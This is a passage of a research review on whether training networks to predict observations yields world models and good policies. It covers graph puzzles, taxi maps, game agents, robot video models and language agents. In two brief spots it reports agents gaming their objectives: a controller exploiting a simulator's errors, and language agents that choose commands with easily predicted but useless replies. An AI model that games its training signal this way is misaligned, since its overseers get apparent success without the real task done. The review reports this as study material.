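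Arvid Frydenlund disputes that next-step prediction is at fault. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024), Frydenlund reproduced the failure but found that networks also failed when they had to predict only the first node. With no later nodes to predict, the networks couldn't learn the cheat, so learning it can't be what directly blocks the solution. When the list kept each path's links in order and the question came before the list, the same kind of network solved the puzzle in every run.

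Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then trained networks by next-step prediction to solve small graphs with shuffled links, hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer nodes during training. If node 8 is hidden, the network can't look up what follows it and has to find 5 by stepping back from 1, which is the first part of finding 8. Training therefore includes easier versions of the puzzle, and the network can learn the steps separately. This disproves the claim that ordinary training can't learn the task, but the method struggled as the graphs grew, so it doesn't show that such training can handle large planning problems.

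*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) makes the original result look even more specific. Next-step training succeeded on the same shape of graph where it had failed before, when the network memorised the links instead of reading them from a list. The network memorised one fixed graph with up to 50,000 nodes, then found paths that it had seen only as separate links, with accuracy as high as 100%. Training worked even when the network practised only the difficult first node. Inside the network, the nodes of each path had moved close together, so it could find the first node with a single comparison instead of a chain of look-ups.

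### Taxi rides and planetary orbits

A network can also predict well with a poor model of the world behind its data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned Manhattan taxi rides into lists of directions such as "north" and "east". The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained networks to predict the next turn on three kinds of route: the shortest, the shortest under varying traffic, and random walks. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, and probes identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

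Vafa and colleagues argue that legal turns are weak evidence of a map. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They prove that a network that always identified the exact set of legal next moves would have recovered the whole map, but one that is nearly always right may be far from recovering it.

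Their own test uses pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. They also forced the networks to take detours:

| Training routes | Score for accepting the same continuations | Valid rides, 1% random detours | Valid rides, 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 69% | 0% |
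| Shortest in varying traffic | 0.05 | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 74% |

Without detours, at least 96% of the rides from each of the three networks were valid. A log of shortest routes has no examples of what to do after a wrong turn, so the problem of unrecorded actions arises again. Random walks include many such examples, yet the map that the researchers reconstructed from the random-walk network's rides still had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. The map was much better when they reconstructed it from correct rides with random errors added at the same rate as the network's errors.

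On the same tests, an Othello network trained on random games did well, but one trained on championship games usually treated two openings as different even when they led to the same board. The random games may have helped because they were more varied or because there were more of them. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports 132,588 championship games and 23.8 million random ones. Longer training helped in the taxi experiments. When Teoh and colleagues went through the random walks six times instead of once, an ordinary next-turn predictor completed 85% of rides with 75% detours. Training the network to also predict its own internal state raised this to 95%.

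*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), also led by Keyon Vafa, tests a network that predicts planetary orbits accurately. The researchers gave it a small amount of data about forces and examined how it extrapolated. If its knowledge had been organised around Newton's mechanics, it should have followed Newton's law of gravity. Instead, the formula that best fitted its answers was nonsensical.

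Anyone with accurate positions over time can still calculate a planet's acceleration and look for a law, as Newton did. But Kepler's laws predict orbits without using forces, so a network trained only on orbits has little need to represent forces. The orbit experiment is therefore evidence against the claim that the force law is easy to extract, but not against the claim that the predictions contain the information needed to find it.

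In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) returned to the taxi case and examined the internal activity of the random-walk network. They found a distinct pattern of activity for nearly every intersection. Using probes, they could also recover the next intersection after a legal move 89% of the time, even for intersections left out of the probes' training. To check whether the network used this map, they changed its internal position to another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then took the correct turn from the new position, compared with 8% when they used patterns for random intersections.

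In their account, the network has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap. When a ride has already been long and the destination is still far away, the signal for the current position weakens, and the network may act as if it were somewhere else. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map. Continuously strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on the hardest detours from 63.1% to 71.9%.

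So the strange map misrepresented what this network knew, although more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed after the repair. For the networks trained on shortest routes, however, the new measurements support Vafa and colleagues. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of the intersections in the network trained on exact shortest paths.

### A value function that knows about pickaxes

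*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) examines the converse question of whether training for reward alone also teaches a network about its world. It studies an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns 1 point the first time it achieves each of 22 goals, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. After 10 billion steps of reinforcement learning, the researchers froze the agent's value function. This function receives the visible surroundings, the inventory and the agent's health, and outputs only the expected return.

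They then edited one or two details of a situation and watched how the estimate changed. For example, the agent can only mine a diamond if it has an iron pickaxe. A value function that simply associated diamonds with reward would give a higher estimate whenever a diamond was in view. Instead, the combination of diamond and pickaxe usually got the highest estimate of the four possible combinations:

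| Fact about the game | Share of situations where the estimates fit it |
|---|---|
| Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe | 96% |
| Mining iron requires a stone pickaxe | 88% |
| Only a ripe plant is ready to eat | 99% |
| Water matters most to an agent that is thirsty and in poor health | 82% |
| A fuller inventory means that fewer rewards are left | 89% |

These results cover a narrow kind of knowledge. The tests with diamonds, iron and plants used situations just before the agent succeeded, so they don't show whether it could work out how to reach a distant diamond. The inventory rule can also mislead the agent. A pickaxe lets the agent mine stone, but the value function typically gives a lower estimate when the agent has one, because a pickaxe also indicates that the agent has already collected many rewards.

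A value function predicts the return, so the experiment shows what a network learns from predicting reward rather than everything it observes. The network learned rules that affect reward, as one would expect from *Reward is Enough*, but its output is a single number, which isn't enough to draw the next frame.

### Why finding information does not show that a network uses it

The list of moves in an Othello game determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could work out the board by itself, and its success would reveal little about the network. One safeguard is to run the same probe on an untrained network. Beckmann and colleagues could predict the latitude and longitude of intersections from the trained taxi network with a score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. But the score for an untrained network of the same design was 0.53, so training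 accounts for only part of the result.

Even if training did produce the information, the network may not use it. Beckmann and colleagues found no direct evidence that the taxi network uses these coordinates, but they did find such evidence for an internal compass that represents the direction of the destination. When they set the compass to north or south, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations. If an edit changes behaviour in the expected way and random edits of the same size do not, that is much better evidence that the network uses the information than a successful probe is.

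A network may also use information in one situation but not in another. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 of the pairs of routes that should have allowed the same continuations. Probes found the correct intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, but 94 pairs still failed the test because the network stopped tracking the location correctly later in the ride.

Extraction can be very easy once someone has found the right direction in the network's activity. The taxi network was trained on random walks, so by default its routes wander and often overshoot the destination. Changing its activity along one direction makes it take nearly the shortest path there. So the network already contained most of what it needed for a much better policy than the one it had learned to imitate.

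The researchers could train and check their probes because they already had the true board, map or rating for every example. In a warehouse, somebody would have to decide which facts matter and label enough examples of each. Experiments in small worlds are therefore good evidence that predictors can contain usable information, but they probably make that information look easier to extract than it would be where nobody already has the answers.

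## Game-playing agents and robots trained on recordings

Agents trained on recordings of games and robots are a practical test of whether predicting the next observation can replace other training objectives. The first well-known ones, from 2021 and 2022, predicted only actions. Newer systems also predict video, which makes them more like the parcel predictor.

### Agents that continue recorded play

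*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied return conditioning to Atari games with the type of network used for language models. The network receives the screen, the action and the return still to come for each of the last 30 steps (50 in Pong), and predicts the next action.

The recordings came from RL agents that were learning the games. Chen and colleagues used 1% of them, or 500,000 steps per game. They compared Decision Transformer with plain imitation and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline RL method that learns the value of each action and deliberately makes low estimates for unfamiliar ones. On their scale, 0 is random play and 100 is a professional player:

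| Game | Decision Transformer | CQL | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Q\*bert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Decision Transformer did much worse than CQL in Q\*bert but better in Breakout, although its Breakout results varied widely between training runs. Across nine sets of recordings of simulated robots that run, hop or walk, it averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for imitation.

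These scores provide little evidence about predicting observations, because the training loss covered only actions. Chen and colleagues found that predicting the states and returns as well didn't improve performance.

A much simpler method, imitating only the best recordings, later did about as well as Decision Transformer. In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) trained a model to imitate the best 10% of the robot recordings. They moved all the reward to the end of each recording, a setting in which earlier work had favoured Decision Transformer. Filtered imitation had an average score of 78.2, Decision Transformer 75.4, CQL 40.8 and plain imitation 38.7. The difference between the first two is smaller than the typical variation between runs, but filtered imitation used half as many parameters and a third of the training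 time.

Omori and colleagues explain that when the reward comes only at the end, the requested return just distinguishes good recordings from bad ones, so discarding the bad ones has much the same effect. They also cite a 2024 comparison in which CQL did better than Decision Transformer when rewards arrived throughout, whereas Decision Transformer had done better on average in 2021.

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) extended imitation to 604 tasks. It describes Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that played Atari games, controlled simulated robots, stacked blocks with a real arm and captioned images. An engineer selected a control task by first giving the network part of a successful recording. Gato scored more than half as well as the expert on over 450 of the tasks, and at least as well as an average person on 23 Atari games.

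The experts in the simulated tasks were mostly separate RL agents, and those that produced the Atari recordings still played better than Gato. Reed and colleagues kept only recordings that earned at least 80% of the expert's return. Gato's training loss included text and actions but not images or joint positions. So Gato shows that one network can imitate hundreds of specialists, but most of the skills it imitated came from RL.

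*RoboCat* (2023) applied Gato's training procedure to robot arms and added a way to gather more data. The network adapted to a new task using 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations, then generated its own recordings for the next round of training.

### Games of chance and learned values

Atari games and simulated walking robots involve little randomness, so they hid the main weakness of return conditioning. Paster and colleagues tested it on a simple gambling task, on Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, and on 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The best possible average score on each was 1:

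| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ESPER, which replaces each return with the average for similar behaviour, did best or tied for best on every task. It uses the same kind of action predictor as Decision Transformer, which suggests that the choice of label caused much of Decision Transformer's failure. Learning values doesn't guarantee a better result, since CQL, which learns them, did worse than Decision Transformer at Connect Four.

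In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) combine prediction with learned values to control robots. They train a network with log loss to predict the return from the camera images and the instruction, assigning probabilities to 201 ranges of return. They use its estimates to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected, then train the policy to predict actions given these labels. When the robot runs, the policy receives the label "better".

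This reduces the influence of luck but doesn't remove it. In the earlier choice between a gamble and a safe option, asking for an above-average result would still produce the gamble 9% of the time.

Amin and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning. They first train on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. The robot then practises, people score its attempts and sometimes correct it, and both networks train on the new recordings. This more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved its failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Both networks learn by prediction, but the system improves because someone defines success and the robot tries to achieve it.

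### Recordings of an agent that is still learning

Recordings of fully trained experts don't show an agent how to improve through practice. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore trained a network on recordings of RL agents from their first attempts until they had mastered a task. The network predicted each action from a history long enough to cover several attempts. To predict well, it had to learn how successes and failures changed the agents' behaviour. On a new task, it improved as its history filled with its own attempts, even though its parameters stayed fixed.

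In one test, the agent had to find an invisible key in a 9-by-9 room and then an invisible door. The recordings covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of locations. The network became almost perfect on test combinations that were mostly new. It matched an agent that had learned by RL to adapt quickly, and in a three-dimensional water maze it came within 13% of that agent's score. A network with the same design that learned only from experts usually failed to find the goal.

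This difference fits the two-button problem, because an expert already knows where the key is. The learning agents had to search for it, so their early actions were not based on hidden knowledge of its location.

The network also learned in fewer attempts than the algorithm it had imitated. The original algorithm pooled the experience of many copies running in parallel, but each recording showed only one copy, so that copy seemed to improve unusually fast for its number of attempts. Training on every tenth attempt of a single agent had a similar effect, because the agent learned from ten attempts between one recorded attempt and the next. The original algorithm still reached slightly higher final scores.

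These experiments show that a predictor can contain a method for improving policies, and not only a fixed policy, so they support the containment claim more strongly than Gato does. They give weaker support to the claim that prediction can replace other training objectives, because the network learned its method from RL agents that were being trained to earn reward.

The main practical limit was memory. The network had to keep two to four whole attempts in memory to learn almost perfectly, and one attempt can last thousands of steps. In *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) compress the older history into a fixed-size summary and report the same final performance with a much shorter memory window.

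*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the recordings of learning with recordings of a demonstrator acting with varying amounts of added noise. The researchers labelled every situation with the action the demonstrator would have taken without noise. This resembles the training procedure that Ortega and colleagues proposed, in which a demonstrator comments on the learner's situation. The network learned from about 710 million steps across 209 tasks, including robot control, driving and the heating of buildings.

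The network was tested on 46 new tasks in ten areas, with demonstrations in its memory. It reached 78% to 102% of the demonstrator's score in four areas and scored lower in the other six, although it greatly outperformed an earlier network on new robot-arm tasks. These tests measure how well the network uses an expert's examples, which is easier than finding a solution by trial and error.

### World models from 2018 to Dreamer 4

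A model that predicts video can simulate the results of actions, so an agent can practise inside it. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built an influential model of this kind in their 2018 paper *World Models*. One network learned to compress each screen of a game into a short list of numbers, and another learned to predict the next list. A small controller then learned from reward. For a racing game, the controller had 867 parameters, while the other two networks together had more than four million.

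In a second game, where the player dodges fireballs, the controller practised entirely inside the simulation and learned to exploit the simulation's errors. One controller survived for about 2,100 steps in the simulation but only about 190 in the real game, no better than random play. Adding more randomness to the simulation made its errors harder to exploit, and controllers trained that way did well in the real game.

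The Dreamer agents divide the work in a similar way. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer 3, and *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4.

| System | Parts that learn by prediction | Parts that learn to increase reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber's agent | Image compressor and simulator | Controller |
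| Dreamer 3 | World model, including rewards | Policy, with the help of a value function |
| Dreamer 4 | World model, rewards and a first version of the policy | Final policy, with the help of a value function |

Dreamer 3 was the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings or a training curriculum. Its developers tested how much each kind of prediction contributed by stopping either the image predictions or the reward and value predictions from shaping the network's internal representations. The agent depended mainly on the image predictions. This is good evidence that predicting observations can supply most of the information a policy needs, even though the policy itself learns from reward.

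Dreamer 4 learns to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recordings of people playing, with their mouse and keyboard actions, and never plays the real game during training. First it learns to predict the video. Then it also learns to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as mining iron, which the researchers defined from events in the recordings. Finally, RL improves the policy inside a game simulated by the large network that predicts the video. That network stays fixed during this phase, and only the small networks for the policy and value function change. A penalty keeps the policy close to human play, which should make the simulator's errors harder to exploit.

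Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games. It found diamonds in 0.7% of them, which no earlier agent had done after learning only from recordings. Experienced people need about 20 minutes on average to find one. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, a necessary step, in 29% of games. An imitator built on Gemma 3, a model already trained on large amounts of text and images, made one in 11%. An imitator built on Dreamer 4's video predictor did better than the Gemma version, and RL in the simulator improved it further, especially on the harder steps. Prediction therefore gave the agent useful knowledge, and it became more skilled when it was also trained on reward. The agent received a fixed sequence of tasks leading to diamonds, so it didn't have to plan that sequence.

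The world model needed actions for only a small part of the recordings to get most of their benefit. When Hafner and colleagues gave it actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours, it gained 85% of the benefit of having all of them on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. In a second test, they gave it actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, along with video without actions from two very different regions, and it still gained 76% to 80% of the benefit in those regions. This suggests that a model can learn how a world works mostly from video without actions, and learn what its own actions do from much less data.

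But a video model can predict what usually happens in recordings instead of what a particular action would cause. In Oasis, an earlier simulator of Minecraft, a person who placed a few blocks soon saw large structures that they hadn't built. Such structures are plausible in a recording because recorded players often continue building. A person could complete 14 of 16 test tasks inside Dreamer 4's simulator but only 5 in the larger version of Oasis.

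Dreamer 4 has two safeguards against overly optimistic simulations. Its video predictor doesn't receive the agent's task as input, so the goal of getting a diamond can't cause one to appear in the simulation. The predictor also trains on a general sample of the recordings, because training on recordings selected for success would bias it toward simulating success.

### Robots that predict video and actions together

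There are far fewer recordings of robots' actions to train on than videos on the internet. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model predicts an internal summary of the coming frames instead of their pixels.

Someone gives the robot a goal by supplying a picture of the desired result. The program considers many sequences of movements, predicts the summary that each would produce, and chooses the sequence whose predicted summary is closest to the picture's. In two laboratories that were not represented in the training data, robot arms picked up objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. No part of the system learned from reward, but people also supplied pictures of intermediate stages, which reduced the planning required. V-JEPA 2 is good evidence for the weaker replacement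 claim, that prediction can be enough for training if a simple rule chooses the actions. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes a later system, CAPE, that also predicts several possible futures as summaries and compares them with a goal.

World action models, which became prominent in 2026, generate actions without searching through candidates. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe DreamZero, which has 14 billion parameters and started as a general video generator. It receives an instruction such as "fold the shirt" and predicts the next stretch of video together with the movements that would produce it. Written with g for the instruction,

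P(video, actions | past, g) = P(video | past, g) × P(actions | past, g, video).

The first factor predicts what a successful demonstration would look like, and the second finds the actions that fit it. The instruction specifies the goal, and the model learns from the demonstrations what achieving it involves.

The main version of DreamZero learned from about 500 hours of recordings in which people remotely controlled a two-armed robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. Ye and colleagues compared it with models that predict only actions from images and instructions. These other models had already trained on thousands of hours of other robot recordings. The researchers tested every model in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects and gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. On familiar types of task, DreamZero averaged 62.2%, compared with 27.4% for the best of the other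 models. On ten new tasks, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it averaged 39.5%, compared with 16.3%.

These scores overstate how often the robot finishes a task. In a separate test of new tasks with a one-armed robot, DreamZero scored 49% with partial credit but completed 22.5% of attempts. Its rivals completed 12.5% and 7.5%. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of predicting video, because DreamZero began with a video generator and the rivals began with models of still images and text.

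A further experiment separates the effect of video from that of recorded actions more clearly, because the added recordings contained no actions to imitate. Adding 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of video of another robot, improved DreamZero's score on new tasks by more than 42% relative to its earlier score.

Most of DreamZero's failures began with a mistaken video prediction, which the robot then carried out accurately. After each stretch of movement, which lasts up to 1.6 seconds, DreamZero replaces its predicted frames with real ones. This keeps old video errors from accumulating, but it can't reverse physical mistakes such as dropping a glass. Predicting a successful future can also repeat the error of return conditioning when success depends on chance.

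Zhang and colleagues point out that generating detailed video and predicting precise movements may conflict as training goals for one network. *ZimaBlue* (2026) criticises many joint models for using the same short time span for both, since visible changes and small motor corrections happen at different speeds. People also state the robot's task in different ways. *Zero-WAM* (2026) describes a model that follows a video of a person doing the task, because a video can show movements that are hard to put into words.

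### Pixels or an internal summary

LeCun argues that predicting every pixel wastes capacity on details that don't affect decisions, such as the exact movement of leaves. He favours joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), such as V-JEPA 2, which convert observations into summaries and predict one summary from another.

Randall Balestriero and LeCun gave evidence for this in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features for Perception* (2024). They separated small photographs into components by how much of the pixel variation each explains. A classifier given only the components explaining the top 90% of the variation named the object correctly 45% of the time, while one given the components explaining the bottom 20% was right 55% of the time. A network trained to reduce pixel error first learns the components that explain the most variation, so it may learn the most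 useful information last.

The experiment concerns naming objects rather than controlling a robot, but the argument resembles the earlier case of cardboard texture and the mark on a parcel. Balestriero and LeCun also proved that hiding parts of an image during training can help, whereas adding random noise to its pixels does not. Dreamer 4 trains its image compressor this way, by having it fill in hidden patches, and its world model predicts the compressed images. So even this "pixel" model predicts a summary, though one that must keep enough detail to redraw the frame.

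Without that requirement, training can fail completely. Let f(x) be the summary of a frame x, and let g be the prediction made from the past. Training tries to reduce

‖g(past) − f(next frame)‖².

If f gives every frame the same summary, g can predict it perfectly and the loss is zero, but the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Log loss on raw observations avoids this because the network can't change what it has to predict.

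Several methods can prevent collapse. Contrastive training makes the network pick the correct next summary from a group, which is impossible if all the summaries are identical. Another method penalises summaries that vary too little between frames. A third treats the summary of the next frame as a fixed target during each update, so training improves the prediction without directly making the target easier to predict. Some systems also calculate the target with a slowly changing copy of the network.

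Hauri and Zenke (2026), in *Dreamer-CDP*, used fixed targets in a version of Dreamer 3 that doesn't redraw frames. They also made the predictor learn faster than the network that produces the summaries, so that its predictions stayed up to date. They tested it in Crafter, the simplified version of Minecraft, after a million steps of play. The Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements:

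| Agent | Main prediction used to learn the world model | Crafter score |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 3 | Pixels | 14.5% |
| Dreamer-CDP | Next summary | 16.2% |
| MuDreamer | Actions and values | 7.3% |
| Dreamer-CDP without its new prediction | None of these | 3.2% |

The difference between the first two could be due to chance, and Dreamer 3 collected more total reward, 11.7 against 9.8. So the result shows that predicting summaries can roughly match predicting pixels in this game, but not that it is better. When Hauri and Zenke stopped reward prediction from shaping the world model, the score fell from 16.2% to 12.7%, so predicting summaries supplied most, but not all, of the benefit.

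MuDreamer, inspired by MuZero, predicts values and the actions that led to each situation instead of predicting pixels. It matched Dreamer on robot simulations and games other than Crafter, and did better than Dreamer when researchers added realistic moving backgrounds. Predicting pixels is a particular disadvantage when much of the picture is irrelevant. In Crafter, however, the signal from actions and values was apparently too weak to replace pixel prediction, which complicates the case for learning only what matters to the task.

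Ye and colleagues give the best practical defense of video models. A model that learns its own summaries usually has to learn from scratch how the world moves, whereas DreamZero starts with a generator already trained on huge amounts of internet video. V-JEPA 2 weakens this defense because it learns its own summaries and was also trained on internet video. People can also inspect a video model's predicted frames, or play inside them as they did with Dreamer 4. Mistakes are much harder to notice when the prediction is a list of several hundred numbers.

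Predicting summaries also weakens the containment guarantee. A perfect predictor of summaries may still lack the mark on the parcel, because a summary can omit the mark even when training prevents collapse.

### When better predictions do not improve control

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Nathan Lambert and colleagues trained models to predict the next state of simulated machines, then used the models to plan actions. Models that gave recorded data a higher probability didn't reliably lead to more reward. In a pole-balancing task, they altered a model so that it predicted almost as well as before but controlled the pole much worse.

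A model's average error covers all the recorded situations, but a planner depends on the model's accuracy in the situations its own actions lead to. When balancing a pole, a small error near the point where the pole starts to fall can ruin the plan, while a larger error in a position the planner never reaches does no harm. Planning can also make errors matter more, because the planner searches for actions the model rates highly, including those it overrates. Lambert and colleagues proposed giving more weight in training to data close to good behaviour. This can improve control, but it requires identifying good behaviour first.

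Newer video models have a similar problem. Huang, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression Forcing* that methods for making video look realistic preserve the wrong information about the past. They train a compressor to put movement first in its summary and fixed visual detail later. The world model can then give movement more influence when it predicts the next frame. The model still predicts pixels, so the method is a compromise between the two sides of the dispute.

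DreamZero provides some evidence in the other direction. Ye and colleagues found that larger video generators predicted video more accurately and controlled the robot better. This is less surprising for DreamZero than for a planner, because the robot acts out the predicted video almost directly. An error in the predicted position of the robot's hand immediately affects the task, though one in the wallpaper may not.

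## Language agents that learn to predict their environment's replies

A language agent is a language model that acts by writing commands. It might ask a computer for a list of files, read the reply and then decide which file to open. The reply is an observation, like the parcel arm's camera frame. Standard RL trains the agent to write commands that lead to success, but leaves the replies out of the training loss. In 2026 several groups trained agents to predict the replies as well, and one group tested whether better prediction was the reason the agents improved.

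### Adding replies to the training loss

A common form of RL for language agents is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns a reward r of 1 or 0. The attempt's advantage is

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes the commands in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing, even though it has read many error messages, file listings and test results. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 44% of groups.

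Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, make use of the replies by adding a second term to the loss:

L = L(GRPO, on commands) − λ × (1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | everything before xₜ).

The sum runs over the N pieces of text in the computer's replies, and λ is 0.05. In the parcel predictor's terms, reward trains the first factor, P(a | h), and log loss trains the second, P(o | h, a), inside one network. The extra term adds almost no computation, because the network already produces these probabilities when it reads the replies. Papailiopoulos and Shrivastava, in *ECHO Terminal Agents Learn World Models for Free*, describe the change as simply no longer masking out the terminal's output.

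They trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on 8,770 command-line tasks, then tested them on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public set of 89 tasks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Starting model | Before RL | RL on reward alone | ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1.6% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| The same, after expert demonstrations | 5.6% | 7.6% | 7.9% |
| 14 billion parameters | 4.3% | 5.2% | 10.8% |

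With five attempts at each task, successes out of 445 rose from 12 to 23 in the first row and from 34 to 35 in the second. The evidence is stronger on 100 held-out tasks of the kind used in training, where ECHO beat RL on reward alone by 5 to 10 points for all three models. On those tasks, ECHO without any demonstrations also matched RL that started from about 15,000 demonstrations. Much of what the demonstrations taught may therefore have been how a terminal responds.

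Shrivastava and colleagues also measured log loss on the environment's replies to a larger model's commands. On the held-out tasks, ECHO reduced the smaller model's loss from 0.29 to 0.07 per piece of text. RL on reward alone hardly changed the loss, yet it raised the same model's success rate from 34.2% to 54.9%. So an agent can get much better at its tasks without getting noticeably better at predicting replies.

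The weight λ has to be small. At 0.1, performance stopped improving or fell. At 0.2, some agents ended up writing commands whose replies were easy to predict but no longer useful.

Another experiment comes close to testing the replacement claim. The researchers took their best 8-billion-parameter agent and trained it for up to 100 more steps without reward, using only log loss on the replies. The agent still attempted tasks but received no signal of whether it had succeeded. Its success rate rose by 3.8 points on familiar tasks, 10.0 on writing Python scripts and 5.2 on a mixed set of unfamiliar tasks, but fell by 3.9 on another unfamiliar set. For the three unfamiliar sets, the researchers had to discard attempts that contained invalid commands, because otherwise the agent mostly learned to predict its own failures. They suspect that the Python tasks improved most because Python error messages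 often point directly to the mistake.

These figures are each run's best during the extra training, which began after the agent had already been through 500 steps of RL. They show that prediction alone can sometimes improve an agent that already acts sensibly, but not that it can produce one.

### Rewarding predictions with the right meaning

Log loss on text depends on the exact wording. Suppose the reply is "On the side table you see a mug and a tomato." A model that predicted "The table has a tomato and a mug on it" would have the objects and their location right, but its loss would be high because it gave the actual words a low probability.

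Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, reward the meaning instead. The model reads the history and a command, reasons in writing, and then writes the reply it expects. An embedding model E turns texts into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If ŝ is the predicted reply and s the real one, then in the household game described below

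reward = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s)) < 0.2, and 0 otherwise.

GRPO trains the model to earn this reward, and the model never learns whether it completed a task.

Rewarding a model for one good guess doesn't teach it probabilities. If a mug is in the drawer 60% of the time and in the cupboard 40%, the model gets the most reward by always guessing "drawer", whereas log loss would teach it both probabilities. The theorem that a predictor's probabilities determine values therefore doesn't apply to a model trained with this reward.

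Yu and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and on τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service:

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Log loss on exact wording | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| Reward for similar meaning | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| RL on task success | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Exact wording, then RL on task success | 80.4% | 40.3% |
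| Similar meaning, then RL on task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Learning to predict worked as well as learning from success on τ²-Bench, but produced less than a third as much improvement on ALFWorld. On both benchmarks, an agent trained on the prediction reward before RL scored higher than one trained by RL alone.

Training agents to predict the exact wording of the environment's replies made them worse. ECHO also trains on exact wording, but it gives that loss term a small weight and trains the agent's commands at the same time. In the version that failed, the model practised writing replies without any reasoning, and may have lost the habit of reasoning before it acted. Later RL repaired the damage, bringing the model back to 80.4% on ALFWorld.

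Yu and colleagues tested whether prediction caused the gains by training another model on the same data and rewarding it only for using the right format. It reached 15.1% on ALFWorld, barely above the untrained model's 13.0%. They concluded that learning to predict replies caused the rest of the gains.

### An audit with wrong answers and coin flips

Che, Yan and colleagues put that conclusion to a harder test in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (September 2026). They used the same reward for similar meaning and the same 7-billion-parameter starting model, and compared four conditions. The first model received no further training. The other three were trained in the same way except for the reward. The second model earned its reward by predicting the true next reply. For the third, the researchers shuffled the replies among the training examples, so the model might earn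 a reward for answering "open the fridge" with a description of a desk. For the fourth, a coin flip decided each reward.

Each model then attempted every ALFWorld task 64 times. In one version of the test, the prompt listed all the actions the game would accept at that moment. In the other, the model had to work out a valid action itself. Another language model judged whether each agent correctly predicted the effects of 1,200 actions that were not in its training data.

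| | No training | True replies | Mismatched replies | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | 45.8% | 57.0% | 27.3% | 52.8% |
| Listed actions: attempts that succeeded | 11.5% | 37.3% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Listed actions: tasks solved at least once | 56.2% | 83.9% | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Unlisted actions: attempts that succeeded | 0.02% | 9.0% | 14.5% | 14.3% |
| Unlisted actions: tasks solved at least once | 1.1% | 52.9% | 70.8% | 74.1% |

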